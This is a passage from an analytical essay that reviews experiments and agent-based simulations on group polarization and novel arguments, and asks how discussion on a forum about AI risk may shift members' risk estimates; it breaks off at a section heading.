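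No one in this example has to hear more arguments for one side than the other. The model also helps explain why groups backing the favourite became bolder and groups backing the underdog did not. A bet on the favourite pays only if that team wins by more than a margin set by bookmakers, but fans mostly discuss which team will win. Substituting that question for the one about the margin bunches the bolder bettors together on the favourite's side and has much less effect on the underdog's side.

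Gabbay points out elsewhere that both standard theories predict polarization in any like-minded group discussing a question of judgement, however its members' opinions are spread. The football results clearly contradict that prediction. Groups also shifted more when their members disagreed more at the start, which fits an explanation based on how majorities form.

This account may not apply to forecasts, because it depends on a mismatch between what people discuss and what the experimenter measures. If a group discusses the probability of an AI catastrophe and then states that probability, there may be no mismatch. If three people start at 60%, 75% and 90%, their estimates are evenly spaced on the scale they are discussing, so this mechanism gives no reason to expect them to end above 75%.

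### Do the results apply to probabilities?

Risk estimates are forecasts, and the closest experiments come from a group of psychologists in Mannheim, who began with the standard dilemmas. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Kogan (1970), in *Pessimism-Optimism and Risk Taking in Individual and Group Contexts*, asked participants for the lowest odds of success they would accept and for the actual chance that the risky option would succeed. When groups discussed the actual chance, their estimates fell. Discussing such dilemmas can therefore make people more willing to recommend a gamble, as in the risky shift, and can also make them think a gamble is less likely to succeed. Someone who knew only the results on advice would probably have predicted that the estimates would rise.

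Lamm and Trommsdorff (1974), in *Group Influences on Probability Judgments Concerning Social and Political Change*, asked 46 male students to estimate the probability that each of 14 desirable conditions would exist by 2000, such as a working week of 30 hours or less, or peace between Israelis and Arabs. A few months later, 33 of the students discussed each item in groups of three or four for up to seven minutes and agreed on an estimate for it. They then gave private estimates again. The other 13 answered a second time alone.

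Discussion barely changed the average estimate, which was 48% beforehand, 46% in the groups' joint estimates and 47% in the later private ones. The groups' averages became more extreme, moving from 19 to 28 points away from 50%, but the typical individual estimate was about 28 points away throughout.

A group's average can become more extreme even if no member's view does and discussion has no general tendency to raise estimates. Suppose two people start at 20% and 80% on one question and both end at 80%. Their average moves from 50% to 80%, but each person is still 30 points from the middle. If they start at the same estimates on another question and both end at 20%, their average falls by 30 points, so the average change across the two questions is zero.

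Lamm and Trommsdorff suspect that the more extreme members had disproportionate influence. Students whom others ranked as persuasive changed their estimates least, and students with more extreme estimates were more confident in them. These results fit Friedkin's explanation at least as well as persuasive-arguments theory. Persuasive members might have had better arguments, but the experimenters counted contributions and interruptions and did not analyse what people said.

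Lamm, Trommsdorff and colleagues (1980) did look at the arguments in a later experiment, *Group Influences on Success Expectancies Regarding Social Influence Attempts*. Twenty-four groups of three men considered 16 tactics for persuading someone, such as one an employee might use to get a promotion from his boss. Half of the groups judged how likely each tactic was to work, and half judged how well they could carry it out themselves. The men answered privately after discussing each tactic for three minutes. Another 23 men thought about the tactics alone and took notes.

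The men who had discussed the tactics became more pessimistic. Their judgments of their own performance shifted by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Their judgments of likelihood shifted by about a fifth of a point, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Thinking alone produced no significant change.

An independent judge then sorted the arguments in recordings of 20 of the groups. On average, 63.5% of the arguments were pessimistic. For a given tactic, groups with a higher share of pessimistic arguments tended to shift further toward pessimism, with an average correlation of 0.54, as persuasive-arguments theory predicts. The method is a useful model for studying a forum because it counts arguments separately from bare statements of opinion. However, the correlation doesn't establish that the arguments caused the shifts, since people who were already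 becoming more pessimistic would also be likely to produce more pessimistic arguments.

Other features of the data fit the theory less well. Groups became more pessimistic even on tactics where they had no clear initial leaning, and groups that began optimistic did not become more so, so something other than the initial leaning was pushing toward pessimism. Lamm and colleagues think it was modesty, since a man who says he could easily persuade his boss may seem boastful. Alternatively, discussion may tend to bring up obstacles, so that most of the arguments are pessimistic even in a group with no leaning. The imbalance would then come from the way people approach a topic, which could matter for a forum devoted to what might go wrong with AI.

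The same paper calls the evidence on likelihood estimates "inconsistent". It reviews an experiment, published in 1978, in which Trommsdorff had groups discuss the probability of undesirable developments in society, such as worldwide inflation, and discussion had no effect. Estimating the probability of such events is more like estimating AI risk than advising an engineer is, because the outcome would be bad for everyone and nobody in the group can do much about it. So although *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* found evidence of polarization in almost all of its eleven experiments, the results on choice dilemmas are a poor guide to how far, or even in which direction, a discussion will move a forecast.

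### Students, short discussions and a narrow set of questions

The experiments share limits that have little to do with either theory. Most participants were students who discussed each question for a few minutes in groups formed for the experiment. Forum members may return to a question for years, know one another's reputations, and have time to check arguments. The extra time could expose them to more one-sided arguments, or give them more chances to find flaws in arguments they have already accepted.

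Polarization also occurs outside the student laboratory. *Making better decisions in groups*, a 2017 review, cites evidence that jurors move toward harsher or more lenient verdicts after deliberating, depending on which way they leaned beforehand, and that groups of judges take more extreme courses of action than their initial preferences would suggest. But jurors and judges must reach a decision together, so their shifts could come from majority pressure as well as from arguments.

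The choice of questions may be a bigger problem than the choice of people. Almost all the research on the risky shift used a single set of dilemmas, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative. Testing more students cannot correct for that, because it mostly provides information about those dilemmas rather than about dilemmas in general. Myers and colleagues chose their six dilemmas because earlier groups had shifted on them in known directions. This was reasonable for comparing explanations of the shift, but their figures are weak evidence of how often discussion produces one.

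The statistics were also lenient by current standards. Several results come from nine to twelve groups, and in some papers a shift counts as near-significant when chance would produce one that large in that direction up to 10% of the time. Small experiments can miss real effects and tend to exaggerate the ones they find. Most of the comparisons between arguments and positions therefore deserve less confidence than the basic finding that like-minded groups often shift.

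The football experiment, a modern test with people, does not fully support either standard theory. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tried to isolate the mechanism using simulated discussants. It gave them a rule that made them readier to agree with an argument they had not heard before, which should have increased polarization. The rule changed the size of the shift by 0.19 points, too little to establish an increase. This counts only slightly against persuasive-arguments theory, because simulated discussants may not respond to arguments as people do.

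## Whether new arguments cause the shift

Persuasive-arguments theory predicts that a forum member's opinion will stop shifting once she has heard all the forum's arguments, because her opinion already reflects the ones she knows. If familiar arguments also move people, repeating the same ten arguments for AI risk could keep raising members' estimates of that risk for years.

### Valid and new

Vinokur and Burnstein (1978), in *Novel argumentation and attitude change*, tested the importance of novelty with arguments that people had produced in response to choice dilemmas. They expected novelty to matter mostly for highly valid arguments, since an argument that people find unacceptable should not change their minds, however original it is. In their first study, arguments rated highly valid and highly novel seemed more persuasive to participants than arguments that were valid but obvious, or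 novel but invalid.

People can call an argument persuasive without changing their minds, so the second study is more important. Participants read samples of valid arguments, and their attitudes moved toward the side favoured by the novel arguments rather than the familiar ones. Suppose someone considering the engineer's dilemma reads three reasons to stay that everybody thinks of, such as the pension, and three equally valid reasons to leave that few people think of. Given this result, we would expect her to come to favour leaving, even though the numbers are equal.

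However, an argument that few people think of may also take more ingenuity to find, and readers may be responding to the ingenuity rather than the novelty. On a forum, good arguments spread, so the ones a long-standing member has not yet seen are probably weaker on average. In experiments reported in *The paradox of argument strength*, on topics such as railway construction and a full-body health check, adding clearly weak arguments to a strong one made the strong one less persuasive. A long-standing member who sees a new argument for AI risk might therefore not raise her estimate of the risk at all.

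### A chat about Donald Trump

A later experiment found no advantage for new information. Prahl, Van Swol and Kolb (2017), in *Silent minority*, asked participants for their opinion of Donald Trump and gave them nine pieces of information about his character, six negative and three positive. Each participant then joined an online chat in which most people had a negative opinion of him. The other members, who worked for the experimenters, discussed only information that the participant had not read in some chats and only information that she had just read in others.

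Persuasive-arguments theory predicts more polarization in the chats with new information, but Prahl and colleagues found that unshared arguments were no more persuasive than shared ones. Only participants who disagreed with most people in their chat polarized, and only when the chat went over information they had just read. If these participants came to like Trump more while others repeated familiar criticisms of him, their opinions moved in the opposite direction from the arguments they heard. This may be because people already have answers to a familiar criticism and can rehearse them, whereas they have to think about a new one.

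The result counts against the theory, but Trump was an unusual subject. Most participants had probably heard a great deal about him already, so one more item about his character may have added little to their picture of him, even if it wasn't on the list of nine. They also may not have noticed that it was new. In two experiments described in *Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising*, people rated information as about equally novel whether or not they had seen it before (p = 0.47 and p = 0.67). Experimenters therefore cannot assume that people will find unseen material novel.

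### Repeating one's own view

The repetition effect that Brauer and colleagues found can occur without new arguments. They had expected it because, in a 1992 experiment by Downing, Judd and Brauer, participants' attitudes on a political issue became more extreme the more often they stated them.

To separate the effects of speaking and listening, they put 140 students into 35 groups of four whose members broadly agreed on five political issues, such as cutting the military budget. The students in each group met in pairs for 15 one-minute exchanges, in which each had 30 seconds to give an opinion while the other listened without replying. A fixed schedule determined who spoke about what. Each student stated her view on a given issue zero to six times and heard other people's views on it zero to five times. The schedule was arranged so that these two counts were almost uncorrelated.

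Afterwards the students rated each issue on a 29-point scale, so a rating could be at most 14 points from the middle. Each additional time a student had stated her view, her rating was 0.09 points further from the middle, after allowing for her starting opinion, so six statements added about half a point. Each additional time she had heard someone else's view added 0.05 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. But each additional *person* she had heard from added 0.21 points (p = 0.051).

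Novelty would predict the effect of hearing from more people, because three people are likely to offer more new arguments than one person speaking three times. But a student who hears from three people also learns three positions, so social comparison can explain the effect too, as Brauer and colleagues acknowledge. The effect of speaking is harder for the theory to explain unless students thought of new arguments as they spoke. The experimenters transcribed discussions from 16 groups and found little sign of that. Repeated statements did not have a reliably larger effect in groups that voiced more different arguments (a correlation of 0.28), but they did in groups whose members reused one another's arguments more often (0.62). Both correlations could be too high, because the experimenters picked groups in which repetition had an unusually large or small effect.

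A second experiment tested reuse directly in a freer discussion, in which 44 groups of three talked for 16 minutes. In half of the groups, the experimenters told one member to use the others' arguments in what she said. In the other half, they told everyone to avoid this. The instructions only partly worked. In ten groups that the experimenters transcribed, members reused arguments an average of eleven times when one of them had been told to, and six times when everyone had been told not to.

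| | Change in extremity per statement of one's own view |
|---|---|
| All groups | 0.29 |
| One member reuses the others' arguments | 0.44 |
| Members avoid reusing arguments | 0.14 (not distinguishable from zero) |

Hearing more statements from other people again had no detectable effect. The difference between the two kinds of group was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). The difference became clearer when the experimenters left out one group whose members said at least thirty times that they knew nothing about an issue. The exclusion was reasonable, but they made it after seeing the results.

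Brauer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people feel validated when someone else uses their argument, and conclude that it must have been a good one. They regard this as an extension of persuasive-arguments theory. In the log-odds formula, the weight of a known argument might rise from 0.2 to 0.3 because somebody repeated it. Giving it more weight can be sensible if the other person checked the argument independently. In the experiment, the member who reused arguments was following instructions, so her apparent approval was weak evidence, but the others could not have known this.

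A forum member may react in the same way when others quote her post. Her existing reason for concern now seems stronger to her, although she has learned no new one. A member who reads the post but never writes anything would not get this effect.

### How much of a discussion is new

If new arguments cause the shift, a discussion can move people only as far as it gives them arguments they don't already have, and most discussions do this inefficiently. Groups tend to spend more time on what everybody already knows than on what only some members know, a tendency called shared-information bias. Some of this bias is due to probability alone, since the more members know something, the more likely it is that one of them will mention it.

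Suppose four people discussing a question all know the same four arguments, and each knows two more that nobody else knows, making twelve in total. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning each argument she knows, about 5.4 of the twelve will come up on average, including 3.0 that everyone already knew. Each person will hear an average of only 1.8 of the six arguments that are new to her. If a longer discussion raises the chance of mentioning an argument to 60%, she will hear 3.6 of them. Longer discussions therefore expose people to more new arguments, mainly because the familiar ones run out first.

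Social motives add to the bias. People look for support for the opinions they already hold, and familiar information makes agreement easier. The bias tends to be stronger when a group is short of time or wants to settle the matter, and when the question is a matter of judgement with no demonstrably correct answer. It tends to be weaker when members care most about making the best decision.

A three-minute laboratory discussion may thus give each person only one or two new arguments. Those could still account for the small shifts that Myers and colleagues measured, but much of the talk in such experiments is repetition, which has effects of its own. The bias should be weaker on a forum because it sets no deadline, though members who enjoy having others confirm their views can find plenty of threads where that happens.

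### Simulated groups

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, the September 2026 simulation, found no clear effect of novelty in groups of four simulated participants. The members of each group began with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, an average of 1.5, and discussed a question until they agreed. The researchers compared 24 pairs of runs, using three language models and several wordings. In one run of each pair, every participant's profile included a sentence such as "You find it easier to agree with an argument you have not heard before." In the other run, the profiles left it out.

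The average effect is 0.19 points toward the positive end, about what would happen if one of the four participants moved an extra three-quarters of a point and the others did not move. The variation between pairs implies a 90% interval from about −0.02 to 0.40. The effect is therefore not quite distinguishable from zero, but a shift at the top of that interval would be substantial for such a short discussion. The simulation gives little evidence either way about whether the rule works.

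The simulated groups were a poor test of the theory. The extra sentence told participants to be receptive to new arguments but did not supply any. Without it, the groups did not polarize. Their average rating fell by 0.09 points, a pattern that *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* describes as consistent with compromise. A run had only about 2.5 speaking turns, so in a typical run at least one participant said nothing. All the participants in a run used the same language model, so each could probably produce few arguments that the others could not.

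Even a clearer result would reveal little about people. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated three experiments on foreign-policy decisions and compared the results with those from 771 human groups. The simulated groups responded in the same direction as the human groups in five of six comparisons. In one of those five, however, only the human groups showed a clear effect, so a simulation can miss an effect that exists in people. On two of the three tasks, members of the simulated groups ended up closer to one another than people did. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulations to choose which experiments to run with human groups, and the 0.19 points might justify running one on novelty.

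### What each explanation predicts over time

The two explanations predict different changes in a forum member's estimate over months and years. To see what the novelty explanation predicts, suppose a forum has 40 risk arguments and 10 counterarguments, all independent and each with a weight of 0.05 in its own direction. A reader starts with an estimate of 5% and reads ten posts a month. Each post presents one of the fifty arguments at random, and she counts an argument only the first time she meets it.

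| Months of reading | Different arguments met, on average | Risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 9 | 6.5% |
| 3 | 23 | 9% |
| 6 | 35 | 13% |
| 12 | 46 | 17% |
| 24 | 50 | 19% |

About nine of the ten posts she reads in her first month contain an argument that is new to her, but only about one does in the twelfth month. Her estimate rises quickly and then levels off near 19%, even though the forum stays as one-sided and she reads as much as before.

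Her estimate should move again when new arguments appear, in the direction those arguments support rather than toward the balance of the whole pool. If members write ten new counterarguments after two years, each with a weight of 0.05, her estimate will fall to about 12% once she has read them. Risk arguments will still outnumber counterarguments two to one, but she has already taken the risk arguments into account.

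Veterans of a one-sided forum may therefore have more to learn from the minority side's arguments. In a possible parallel, *Reasoning about climate change* found that extra time to deliberate affected how people judged arguments against climate change but had no significant effect on how they judged arguments for it. The paper suggests that most participants already knew the arguments for climate change and had made up their minds about them, while the arguments against were newer to them and took more thought. It did not establish this explanation, and it measured agreement with arguments rather than changes in belief.

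If repeated expression causes the shift, a member's estimate should keep moving for as long as she keeps stating her view, and it should move more if others take up her arguments. Frequent posters should drift further than people who read just as much but write nothing, even in years when nobody produces a new argument. The drift must eventually slow, because at 0.29 points per statement, fifty statements would carry someone from the middle of Brauer and colleagues' scale past the end of it. The experiments tested far fewer statements than an active forum member makes.

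It is also unclear which direction counts as more extreme for a forecast, because that depends on which opinion the member repeats. A member who puts the risk at 30% and keeps arguing that AI is dangerous might go up to 40%. But if she sees herself as someone who expects things to turn out well, repeating that view might bring her down to 20%.

An early rise that levels off would not by itself confirm the novelty explanation. Newcomers also learn early what respected members think, so social comparison would produce a similar curve. And if newcomers who disagree with the forum leave in their first few months, the average among those who remain will rise and then level off even if nobody changes their mind. Stronger evidence would be a shift among veterans after a new argument appeared, in the direction it supports, with no important AI news at the same time. News can change everyone's estimate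 whether or not anyone posts about it.

Comparing frequent posters with silent readers would not show what causes the shift either, since people who post a lot may have held stronger views from the start. A better test would be to survey the same members repeatedly and check whether their estimates change more after months in which they wrote a lot. Even then, some of them may have written a lot because they had just changed their minds.

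### A reading experiment

An experiment could isolate the effect of novelty better than a survey, because the experimenter can randomly assign which arguments are new to each participant. For example, participants could read arguments in two sessions a week apart. They should have read little about AI risk beforehand, so that most of the arguments are unfamiliar at the start.

The experimenter prepares two sets of six risk arguments, A and B, and two similar sets of six counterarguments. Half of the participants are in the risk condition. In the first session, some read set A and the rest read set B. In the second session, they all read set A, which is new only to those who first read set B. The other half of the participants do the same with the counterarguments. At the start and end of each session, everyone estimates the probability that the same catastrophe will happen by the same date.

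Before the second session, all the participants on one side have read the same number of arguments for that side. The key measure is how far their estimates shift during the second session. If novelty drives the shift, new risk arguments should raise estimates, new counterarguments should lower them, and familiar arguments of either kind should have little effect. If repetition persuades people by itself, familiar arguments should shift estimates too. If participants are guessing what the experimenter wants, risk arguments should raise estimates and counterarguments should lower them, whether or not participants have seen the arguments before.

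A fair comparison requires equally strong sets of arguments, so other people from the same population should rate the arguments' validity in advance, and the experimenter should drop any that seem clearly weak. The texts should not show who wrote them, how many votes they received or what the author's own estimate is, because that information would reintroduce social comparison. Participants should also say which arguments they had considered before, since a text they have never seen may contain a familiar argument. They should not write about the arguments between the two estimates, because repeated expression might cause part of the shift.

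The experiment would have to be much larger than those of the 1970s. Suppose that people's changes in log-odds have a standard deviation of 1, and that new arguments shift them by 0.3 more than familiar ones do. That is roughly the difference between staying at 5% and going to 6.6%. An 80% chance of detecting this would require about 175 people in each of the four groups, or 700 in all.

Long-standing forum members would be poor participants for the half of the experiment that uses risk arguments, because few of the arguments would be new to them. They would be more useful for the half that uses counterarguments. If unfamiliar counterarguments lowered their risk estimates and familiar ones did not, that would be good evidence that novelty matters even to people who have read about the question for years.

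## Simulations of people exchanging arguments

A reading experiment can show how one person responds to a set of arguments. On a forum, people also pass arguments on, and their opinions affect whose posts they read next. The combined effect of thousands of such exchanges is hard to predict by intuition, so researchers simulate them. They give simulated people, called agents, a few rules for talking and changing their minds, then run the simulation until opinions settle.

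A simulation can show that certain rules are enough to produce polarization, but not that people follow those rules. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* notes that different rules can produce the same pattern. Seeing that a forum has split into two camps is therefore not enough to tell why it split.

### How agents trade arguments

Mäs and Flache built the first such simulation of persuasive-arguments theory, according to *Mean-field analysis for cognitively-grounded opinion dynamics with confirmation bias* (2024). They wanted to know whether a population could split into opposed camps even if nobody tried to distance themselves from anyone else. Their algorithm has five parts:

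1. *Storage.* There is a fixed list of arguments for and against a position. Each agent keeps a few of them in mind, ranked by how recently it heard them.
2. *Opinion.* As described earlier, this is the average of those arguments, from −1 to +1. Recent arguments count no more than older ones.
3. *Choice of partner.* The computer picks an agent at random and then picks a partner for it, favouring agents with similar opinions. Sociologists call this tendency homophily.
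4. *Adoption.* The partner passes on one of its arguments at random. The first agent always accepts it and ranks it as its most recent.
5. *Forgetting.* If the argument was new to the agent, it drops the one it has gone longest without hearing.

A number *h* sets the strength of homophily. If two agents' opinions differ by *d*, their similarity is 1 − *d*/2, and the chance that one picks the other is proportional to that similarity raised to the power *h*. When *h* is 0, opinions don't affect the choice. If an agent at +⅓ is choosing between another agent at +⅓ and one at −⅓, it is 1.5 times as likely to choose the first when *h* is 1, 3.4 times when *h* is 3, and about 26 times when *h* is 8.

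In one run, Mäs and Flache gave each of 100 agents five arguments for and five against, from a list of thirty on each side, and set *h* to 9. Every agent began exactly neutral. After 10,000 exchanges, opinions had spread across the whole scale, and after 30,000 almost all the agents had divided into two camps of similar size at −1 and +1. The split began by chance. An agent that learned a favourable argument and forgot an unfavourable one moved slightly above zero. It then talked mostly to others who had moved the same way and who supplied more favourable arguments.

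The split depended on strong homophily. Mäs and Flache simulated groups of 20 agents 500 times at each value of *h*, the strength of homophily, from 0 to 8. Every run ended in consensus when *h* was below 3, and one run ended in a split when it was 3. Splits became more common as *h* rose further. With weaker homophily, agents occasionally picked up a counterargument from the other side and spread it on their own side.

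Polarization also depended on agents forgetting arguments. Agents that never forgot would eventually learn the whole list, as the reader in the earlier example did, and return to neutral because the list was balanced. Mäs and Flache found more polarization when agents remembered fewer arguments, since an agent that remembers only a few soon forgets any counterargument it hears.

### An experiment with 96 people

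Mäs and Flache then tested the idea on people. In each session, eight participants at separate computers decided where to build a leisure centre on a line between two towns, from −50 (town A) to +50 (town B). Half of them started with two arguments for town A and one for town B, and the other half with the reverse. Each participant had three exchanges with people who had the same leaning, then four with people who had the opposite leaning.

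The table shows the average change per exchange in an index of how far the group had split into opposed camps.

| What partners exchanged | Same leaning | Opposite leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions only | −0.21 (not distinguishable from zero) | −1.01 |
| Arguments only | +1.71 | −2.75 |
| Both | +1.91 | −2.74 |

The two camps' opinions moved further apart when like-minded participants exchanged arguments, but not when they only learned each other's opinions. This favours persuasive-arguments theory over social comparison as an explanation. When participants then interacted with the other camp, their opinions moved closer together in every condition.

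But the experimenters made the first result easier to obtain. Everyone with the same leaning received the same single argument for the other town, so early partners could offer new arguments for a participant's view but no new ones against it. The experimenters also chose the partners. The experiment therefore shows what happens to people who hear new arguments only for their own view, but not whether people choosing their own partners would favor similar ones strongly enough to end up in that position. Mäs and Flache doubt that homophily is strong enough to explain American divisions over issues such as abortion.

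They also excluded 6 of the 18 sessions because more than one participant had leaned toward the town with fewer arguments. This was necessary to match like-minded partners, but it left only four sessions per condition and removed many of the people for whom one argument outweighed two.

### Favouring agreeable arguments

Agents in that model accept whatever they hear. Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, let agents accept arguments more readily when they already agree with the conclusion. There are four arguments on each side, and an agent's opinion *o* is the number it believes in favour minus the number it believes against, from −4 to +4. The chance that it accepts a new argument in favour is

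**1 / (1 + e^(−β*o*))**

where β is the strength of the bias. For an argument against, the sign of *o* is reversed. At β = 0, the agent accepts half of all new arguments, whichever side they support.

Suppose an agent reads all eight arguments. Its opinion will change on average by

**2 tanh(β*o*/2) − *o*/2**

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. The first term is the pull toward the agent's own side, which comes from the bias. The second is the pull toward the middle, which comes from hearing both sides. For mild opinions the two are equal at β = 0.5. Below that value, balanced reading makes the agent more moderate, and above it the same reading makes a mild opinion more extreme.

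The table applies these formulas to an agent at +2. The last column gives the usual result in Banisch and Shamon's simulated populations, where agents met in random pairs, without homophily.

| β | Accepts a new argument for / against | Average change after reading both sides | What the population does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 50% | −1.0 | Slowly agrees on a moderate view |
| 0.4 | 69% / 31% | −0.2 | Quickly agrees on one extreme |
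| 0.8 | 83% / 17% | +0.3 | Splits into two camps for hundreds of rounds |
| 1.2 | 92% / 8% | +0.7 | Splits into two camps for thousands of rounds |

At β = 0.4, reading balanced arguments makes each individual more moderate, yet the population ends up at an extreme. Once one side gains a small lead, its arguments circulate more, and agents who have begun to lean that way accept them more easily. In these simulations, the two sides were equally likely to win. A forum could therefore agree on an extreme view even if the arguments available at the start were perfectly balanced, and that agreement would not be evidence of which side was right. A forum whose founders leaned one way would be more likely to end up on that side.

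To estimate β, Banisch and Shamon used a 2017 online experiment with 1,078 people in Germany. Each participant read seven arguments for and seven against one of six ways of generating electricity, rated how persuasive each one was, and gave an opinion of the technology before and after reading them. People tended to find arguments for their own side more persuasive, especially if they held strong views. The changes in opinion fitted a β of about 0.5 overall, about 0.3 for gas and biomass, and about 0.6 for coal, solar and wind power.

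These estimates lie on both sides of the threshold, which may explain why some earlier experiments found that balanced arguments polarize people and others did not. Banisch and Shamon suggest that the bias was weaker for gas and biomass because the public had debated them for less time. If they are right, the bias could be strong on a forum that has discussed AI risk for many years. But the participants were volunteers from a survey panel who read the arguments by themselves, so the experiment supports the rule for individuals but not the predictions about groups.

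Homophily and biased processing reinforce each other. When Banisch and Shamon stopped agents at opposite ends of the scale from talking, camps formed at lower values of β and became permanent. When a stricter cut-off blocked exchanges between agents four or more points apart, unbiased agents still reached a moderate consensus, but a small bias made a split the most likely outcome. Banisch and Shamon expect that a tendency to voice arguments that fit one's own view would add to the bias in accepting them, so two mild biases could together have the effect of a strong one.

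Agents can also polarize without exchanging arguments. *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback* (Banisch and Olbrich, 2017) models agents who state an opinion, then become more attached to it if a neighbour agrees and less attached if a neighbour disagrees. In the model, a close-knit group with an initial leaning grows more convinced, and two such groups can hold opposite views indefinitely, even with some contact between them. Upvotes and agreement votes on a forum are also a form of approval, so they could make members more confident in a view without giving them any reason for it.

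### Agents in a world with a true answer

In all these models, neither side is right, so the models can't show whether a group that polarizes is getting closer to the truth. Assaad and colleagues also object that Mäs and Flache's initial distribution of arguments is arbitrary. On factual questions, the truth affects which arguments exist. If a patient has lung cancer, for example, someone is more likely to have a suspicious X-ray to cite.

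In the NormAN framework (Normative Argument Exchange across Networks), each simulation starts with a claim that is either true or false. The computer then generates evidence with probabilities that depend on whether the claim is true. Agents discover some of the evidence, pass pieces of it to their neighbours in a network, and update their beliefs by Bayes's rule. They never forget evidence or count it twice, and they all interpret it correctly.

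Even these ideal reasoners usually polarize. Suppose a claim is true, and each piece of evidence has a 70% chance of favouring it, compared with 30% if the claim were false. Ten people start at 50%, and each finds one independent piece. Those who find favourable evidence go to 70%, and the others fall to 30%. If seven pieces are favourable, the average is 58%. Once everyone has seen all ten, each person's estimate is about 97%, so learning from one another has polarized the group. About one time in twenty, though, most of the ten pieces would point the wrong way, and sharing them would move the group further toward the wrong answer.

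Assaad and colleagues found this pattern in most of 800 simulated discussions, although they had designed the possible evidence to favor neither side. The shift was sharper in larger groups, where more of the evidence entered the discussion early, and weaker when each agent could talk to only a few others.

Which evidence agents choose to share also affects the outcome. NormAN has three rules:

- *Random:* an agent shares any piece of evidence it knows.
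- *Recency:* it usually shares the piece it heard last.
- *Impact:* it shares the piece that most strongly supports its current view.

In *Rational Polarization*, Assaad and Hahn (2024) compared these rules in networks of 50 agents who began 50% confident in a true claim. They gave each of ten pieces of evidence to a different agent. Together, the ten pieces justified an estimate that ranged from 50% to 99% across runs. Under the random and recency rules, every agent reached the justified estimate in every run, even in sparse networks. Under the impact rule, estimates could stay scattered, more so when agents had fewer neighbours.

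The impact rule fails because agents run out of new things to say. In Assaad and Hahn's most balanced set of evidence, the strongest piece in favour would raise someone's confidence from 50% to 90%, and the strongest piece against would lower it to 10%. An agent who hears only one of these pieces from all its neighbours stays at 90% or 10%, although the ten pieces together justify 50%. The weaker evidence has stopped circulating, even though nobody has reasoned badly or tried to mislead anyone. A forum member who posts only her best argument to save her readers time may contribute to the same problem.

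NormAN's good results depend on agents knowing how strongly each piece of evidence bears on the claim. Forum members disagree about this, for instance about how much the misbehaviour of current AI systems reveals about future ones. *Change My View?* (2026) describes a related model, by Freeborn, in which fully rational agents who see identical evidence can still split into factions because they started with different background beliefs. Even perfect sharing leads agents only to the estimate that the evidence justifies, and when that estimate was 50%, they ended at 50% on a true claim.

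### Gabbay's objection

Gabbay objects that the standard theory predicts a shift in every like-minded group, however its members' opinions are spread. Suppose three people, each with different reasons, all want to bet exactly $5 on a team. Persuasive-arguments theory predicts that they will swap reasons and bet more, while a theory based on reaching agreement predicts that they will bet $5 because they already agree.

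In the football experiment by Gabbay and colleagues, the fans chatted online for 20 to 30 minutes, and each could bet up to $7 for charity. Among the 160 groups that agreed on how much to bet, the average bet rose by $1.44 in groups that backed the favourite. It rose by only $0.19 in groups that backed the underdog, which was not distinguishable from zero.

The size of the shift also depended on how far apart the members' initial bets were and on who could talk to whom. Among groups backing the favourite, bets rose by $1.82 when the highest and lowest initial bets were $7 apart, and by $0.92 when they were $3 to $5 apart. Bets rose by $2.10 when all members could talk to each other, and by $1.07 when the boldest and most cautious members could communicate only through the middle member.

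Gabbay and colleagues' model, in which the two members with the closest views of the odds prevail, can explain the effect of the chain. The member in the middle of the chain talks more, which keeps the majority closer to her own bet. In a more detailed version, agents mostly accept messages from people whose views are close to theirs, and each such message makes them less open to distant views, so an early majority tends to hold. Both versions fitted the bets, unlike five alternatives, including one in which groups adopt the middle bet.

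The comparison doesn't rule out persuasive-arguments theory, though, because none of those five alternatives simulated an exchange of arguments. A defender of the theory could reply that fans mostly discussed which team would win, and that most arguments on that question support the favourite. A group backing the underdog might then have heard many arguments against its own bet. Counting the arguments in the transcripts would test this. Gabbay and colleagues also accept that a plausible extension of the theory predicts larger shifts where everyone can talk, because arguments spread more freely.

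The objection still limits what anyone can predict about a forum from its leaning alone. Forums don't require members to agree, but this may matter less than it seems, because 132 of 169 groups reached agreement in the five games where the experimenters did not ask for it.

### What would move a forum

The models suggest several conditions that would affect where a forum ends up. An observer could check some of them from public posts.

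| Condition | Effect in the models | Can an observer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Members mostly read people they agree with | Two camps, if the tendency is strong | Partly: replies and links are public, but reading is not |
| Members forget old arguments | Makes a split easier | Only indirectly, from which arguments keep recurring |
| Members accept agreeable arguments more readily | One extreme if the bias is mild, two camps if it is strong | No: this takes an experiment |
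| Members share only their strongest argument | Scattered estimates | Partly: posts don't reveal what people leave out |
| Members share everything and weigh it correctly | Agreement on the estimate the evidence justifies | Sharing partly, correct weighing no |
| Approval makes members more confident | One extreme in a close-knit group, two camps in separate groups | Vote totals yes, their effect on confidence no |

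To settle near the truth, a forum's members would need to share all their arguments, weigh them correctly, and have evidence that isn't misleading. Nobody can confirm the last condition by studying the forum.

Members of a forum see much the same front page, so they are closer to a group in which everyone hears everyone than to a set of separate pairs. This makes the whole forum more likely to shift in one direction than to split. But the forum may itself be one of two camps in a larger population. An agent inside either of Mäs and Flache's camps would see everyone around it moving the same way and hear almost no counterarguments. A test for homophily should therefore measure how often members link to critics elsewhere and answer them, as well as how members treat one another.

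A widely read post by an outside sceptic would resemble the second half of Mäs and Flache's experiment, in which people encountered the opposing side. If the post's arguments are new to members, who weigh them without bias, their risk estimates should fall. If the estimates stay the same or rise, members may have processed the arguments with bias, found them weak or already known them. To distinguish these explanations, an observer would need to ask members what they had read before and have people outside the forum judge the same arguments.

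## How arguments about AI risk are produced, circulated and lost

In the simulations, the computer supplies the arguments, but on a forum somebody has to think of an argument and find time to write it up. Readers then promote or ignore the post, and later writers repeat or forget the argument. One side can gain an advantage at any of these stages for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. Contest rules, vote totals and published exchanges document a few of these advantages. The evidence for the rest is mostly members' impressions, which conflict.

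### Who bothers to think of objections

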